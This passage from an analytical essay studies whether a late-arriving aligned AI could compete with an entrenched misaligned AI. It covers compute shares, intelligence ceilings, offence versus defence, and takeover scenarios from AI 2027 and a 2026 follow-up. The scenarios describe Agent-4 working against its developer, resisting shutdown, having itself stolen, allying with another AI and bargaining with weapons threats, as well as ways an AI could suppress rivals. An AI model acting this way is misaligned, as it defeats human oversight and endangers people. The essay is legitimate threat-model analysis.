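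The two sides may also put different shares of their resources into the contest. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources spends everything on future influence while the humans spend a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total effort. But a latecomer with 1% that spent a tenth of it, against a rival that spent everything, would make only 0.1% of the total effort.

Some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. A commenter on Christiano's essay gives the example of two gunfighters, the slower of whom realises that the winning strategy is to shoot first when he is already dying. The commenter also thought that, with current technology, a hidden group with a quarter of one per cent of the world's resources would have a good chance of destroying everyone else. Others replied that Christiano's assumption is about which strategies each side has available, not about copying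 an opponent move by move. That reply doesn't help an aligned AI that arrives later, because its rival can strike before it exists. The most complete first strike would be to prevent anyone from building an aligned AI.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to reason from. Some readers thought his list of ways it could fail showed that it was mostly false. Christiano also says that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm instead of outcompeting it. This works against a later aligned AI, since the misaligned AI would be the one able to stop its opponent.

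In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that good values might be a disadvantage even if developers could align AI perfectly. He distinguishes this problem from wasteful competition such as an arms race, in which every party would prefer fewer weapons and so has a reason to agree to a limit. His example of an opponent with no such reason is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would regret the waste and accept a deal to avoid it, but a locust-like system wouldn't. If burning galaxies does speed up expansion, an aligned AI could keep up only by destroying galaxies it wanted to use.

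Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps, including a refusal to lie or steal, the cost of protecting frail humans, and time spent reflecting on what is good. He admits that he can choose whichever opponent makes the problem worst, and that a real rival might have handicaps of its own. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on one scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. An entrenched system need not be locust-like, but it would have survived whatever struggle gave it control, so its values probably wouldn't hold it back much in a fight.

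The usual remedy is to stop such competitors from arising or growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, despite the danger of giving anyone so much control. An entrenched misaligned system already has that control, and it would see the aligned AI as the competitor to suppress.

### How much room lies above human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would be catastrophic, think machines could get near the physical limits. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, estimates how fast a machine could think. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it takes a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine built from 2025 hardware could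 think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

They add that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, one of many groups that turned relatively small leads in science, technology and planning into dominance. At the technology ceiling, two AIs would be equal in science and technology, so planning is the only one of the three in which one AI could still lead. The speed estimate would also be the same for both, because both could use the same transistors.

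In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI and that abilities can plateau, but they deny that a plateau would happen to lie close to the human level. They point out that human minds have many limits too, yet people far surpass chimpanzees. A plateau far above the human level would still matter to an AI that arrives late, because it might reach that plateau with 1% of the compute.

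Other people expect the returns to intelligence to fall off sooner. One argument made on AI forums is that human success depends on intelligence, so evolution should have increased it until the benefits no longer outweighed the drawbacks. The usual reply is that evolution faced limits that don't apply to a data centre. A larger brain needs more food and a wider birth canal, and the human brain uses 15 to 20% of the body's energy. Evolution has also had perhaps only 50,000 to 150,000 years since people began to use language.

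Another forum argument is that equal amounts of effort might raise accuracy from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, with each step adding half as much as the last. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and each of these steps would halve the error rate, so a mind could carry out longer and longer plans.

Most of the debate over intelligence ceilings is about whether AI will far surpass people. A later aligned AI facing an entrenched one needs to know whether ten or a hundred times more compute would still help a mind that is already far beyond people, and neither transistor speeds nor the history of human evolution can settle that.

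### Scenarios in which the two systems meet

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, an aligned AI comes from behind against one that is probably misaligned. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research on AI algorithms 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent, a Chinese project that suspects its own model is misaligned.

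In the story, compute then determines who gets ahead. The US government has given OpenBrain most of the other American companies' compute, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. China as a whole had about 12% in 2026. OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent. At first the two sides are in a cyberwarfare deadlock because their models are equally capable. But AI systems now do the research on both sides, so clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. Two months later, the aligned Safer-3 makes research 200 times as fast, compared with 150 times for DeepCent-1, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

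These figures measure each project's speed against its own speed without AI, so the real gap is probably wider than four to three. Safer-3 gives the US president three options: hold back, race, or make a deal. He chooses to race, expecting he can still make a deal before a war turns nuclear.

The aligned latecomer in *AI 2027* regains the lead because it has about five times as much compute as its rival. The rival has been ahead only briefly and isn't entrenched. The story is also only one possible course of events. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing the strategy of superhuman AI systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

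A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), changes two premises. Three American companies are close competitors, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, forms an alliance with the Chinese model Deep-2, and persuades more than a dozen countries to run it. The United States backs the aligned AI, Elara-3, and has far more compute for training AI than the rest of the world combined. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They also expect Elara-3 to pull far ahead soon, so they offer a deal while they still have weapons to threaten with.

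The three AIs agree to divide space, with 50% going to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 and 25% to Elara-3, which also keeps Earth. Agent-4 and Deep-2 thus get three-quarters of space despite being the weaker side. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller but certain share to risking everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to gamble.

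These motives would have to be very strong. If Elara-3 would win a war 90% of the time and cared only about its expected share, it would refuse any share below 90%. To accept 25%, it must either value winning through war at most 28% as much as winning without one (0.25 / 0.9), or be so averse to risk that a quarter of space is worth at least nine-tenths as much to it as the whole.

The weaker side would have much less leverage if it were the aligned one. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could threaten people whom Elara-3 cared about, but an entrenched misaligned system might not care about anyone. A latecomer could still offer to spare it the damage of a war. If the latecomer had a 1% chance of winning and a war would destroy 5% of all resources, the entrenched system could expect about 94% of the original resources from fighting (0.99 × 0.95), so it would gain by giving up anything less than about 6%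 to avoid a war. The latecomer could expect just under 1% from fighting, so both sides would benefit from a deal that gave the latecomer between 1% and about 6%.

The rivals would also have to enforce the deal. In the 2026 scenario, they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to uphold the terms, and they run it on most of the world's AI chips. The idea comes from *AI 2027*. *AI 2027 Response* doubts that two rivals would risk this, because a model's values are spread through its whole architecture and might be impractical to extract and build into a successor. The rivals might prefer to fight, or to agree on a kind of Russian roulette in which chance decides which of them survives. The roulette would need enforcement too, because the loser would have to submit.

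Some of the same people now want to avoid such a contest. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from Kokotajlo's team, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen and his co-authors want companies in several countries to scale up slowly. If that worked, no system would be in sole control for years.

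### Keeping a latecomer small

Neither story has an aligned AI starting with a small share against a rival that already controls nearly everything, but both include tools that such a rival could use. In the 2026 scenario, inspectors search data centres for traces of Agent-4 and cut the cables that let chips work together on training. Factories then spend nearly a year making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. If an entrenched AI replaced the world's chips with ones that could run only itself, a later AI would have no compute.

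According to *AI 2027*, a secret cluster with 5% of the previous compute could do research only about 5% as fast, so it couldn't compete with large data centres that were allowed to operate. A later AI relying on such a cluster might still reach the technology ceiling eventually, but with little hardware.

A short delay could make that stock small. *AI 2027* suggests that an economy run by robots might double in less than a year, and perhaps eventually in a few weeks. If two sides grow at the same rate from the same starting size but one starts later, the earlier side is 99 times as large once it is about 6.6 doublings ahead. That takes less than seven years if its economy doubles every year, but only about six months if it doubles every four weeks. Growth slows as resources run out, which would let the later side catch up if its rival had left it enough resources to keep growing.

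### Four divisions of compute

The table shows the latecomer's expected score in a contest with equal starting positions, using the formula above. The latecomer's share is its fraction of the two sides' combined compute. Both sides have reached the task ceiling in the first row, and neither has in the others.

| How strength rises with compute | Latecomer has 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
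| Not at all (task ceiling) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| As in the language-model error example (β = 0.154) | 33% | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| As in Connect Four and Pentago (β = 0.55) | 7% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| In proportion (β = 1) | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| As in Hex (β = 1.25) | 0.3% | 6% | 50% | 94% |

Equal starting positions are a generous assumption, and the first row leaves out the size of each side's force. To include it, suppose an attacker needs D times the defender's force to win. If D is 10, a defender can hold out against nine times its own force. When ability is capped, force is proportional to compute, so the weaker side survives if D is larger than the compute ratio. Without a cap, each unit of the larger side's compute is also more effective. The next table multiplies the compute ratio by that extra effectiveness, using β from the error example and from Connect Four. This counts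 some chips twice, since a side that runs larger models can run fewer copies, so the last two columns are probably too high.

| Latecomer's share | Weaker side | D needed to survive, ability capped | Ability rises slowly (β = 0.154) | Ability rises faster (β = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Latecomer | 99 | 200 | 1,240 |
| 10% | Latecomer | 9 | 13 | 30 |
| 50% | Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | Entrenched system | 9 | 13 | 30 |

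With 1% of the compute, a latecomer would lose almost any direct conflict, even if its minds were individually as capable as its rival's. It could survive only if defence had an extremely large advantage over attack, though a task ceiling would make the required advantage roughly 2 to 12 times smaller. Survival could still be worth a great deal, since 1% of the galaxy's 200 billion stars is two billion. But strong defence would also protect the rival, so the latecomer would keep its share and be unable to enlarge it.

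A task ceiling might matter most for a latecomer with 10% of the resources. A defence advantage of about tenfold would protect it if ability were capped, but not if ability kept rising with compute. Without that advantage, its best hope is a contest that depends on skill and has a low ceiling, so that a numerical advantage matters little. If β were 0.55, the latecomer would have about a one in four chance of winning such a contest, which might persuade the rival to offer terms.

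If the later AI has 50% of the compute, an intelligence ceiling makes no difference, because two sides with the same knowledge and compute are equally capable wherever the ceiling is. The outcome then depends on their positions. If defence is stronger, both survive. If attack is stronger, whoever strikes first wins, and the entrenched system would probably have more weapons ready.

A latecomer could hold 90% of the compute if its entrenched rival's power came from controlling governments or weapons instead of chips. An intelligence ceiling would then protect the rival. For example, a rival that could only be beaten by a twentyfold advantage would survive if ability were capped, but could lose if ability rose quickly with compute. The second case is closest to *AI 2027*, where the aligned side's extra compute gradually turns into greater ability.

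Nobody knows what D would be at the technology ceiling. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are sure that defence wins in space. A commenter on his talk puts the probability that it does at perhaps 80%, and so estimates that letting locust-like systems compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. The same commenter worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If it could be triggered, a side with very few resources could destroy everything unless someone policed all of space. An entrenched system that feared this would have a strong reason not to tolerate even a tiny independent rival.

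The balance probably also depends on the target. Defence may be strong for isolated computers and encrypted data, but living things may be much harder to protect. When the developers in *AI 2027* ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers a plan for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. These organisms would probably destroy the biosphere. A machine could survive that, but the people an aligned latecomer was protecting could not. Christiano suggests that people could reduce this exposure by living in isolation or, in the extreme case, by going into cold storage for an AI to revive later, though he thinks most of them would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary.
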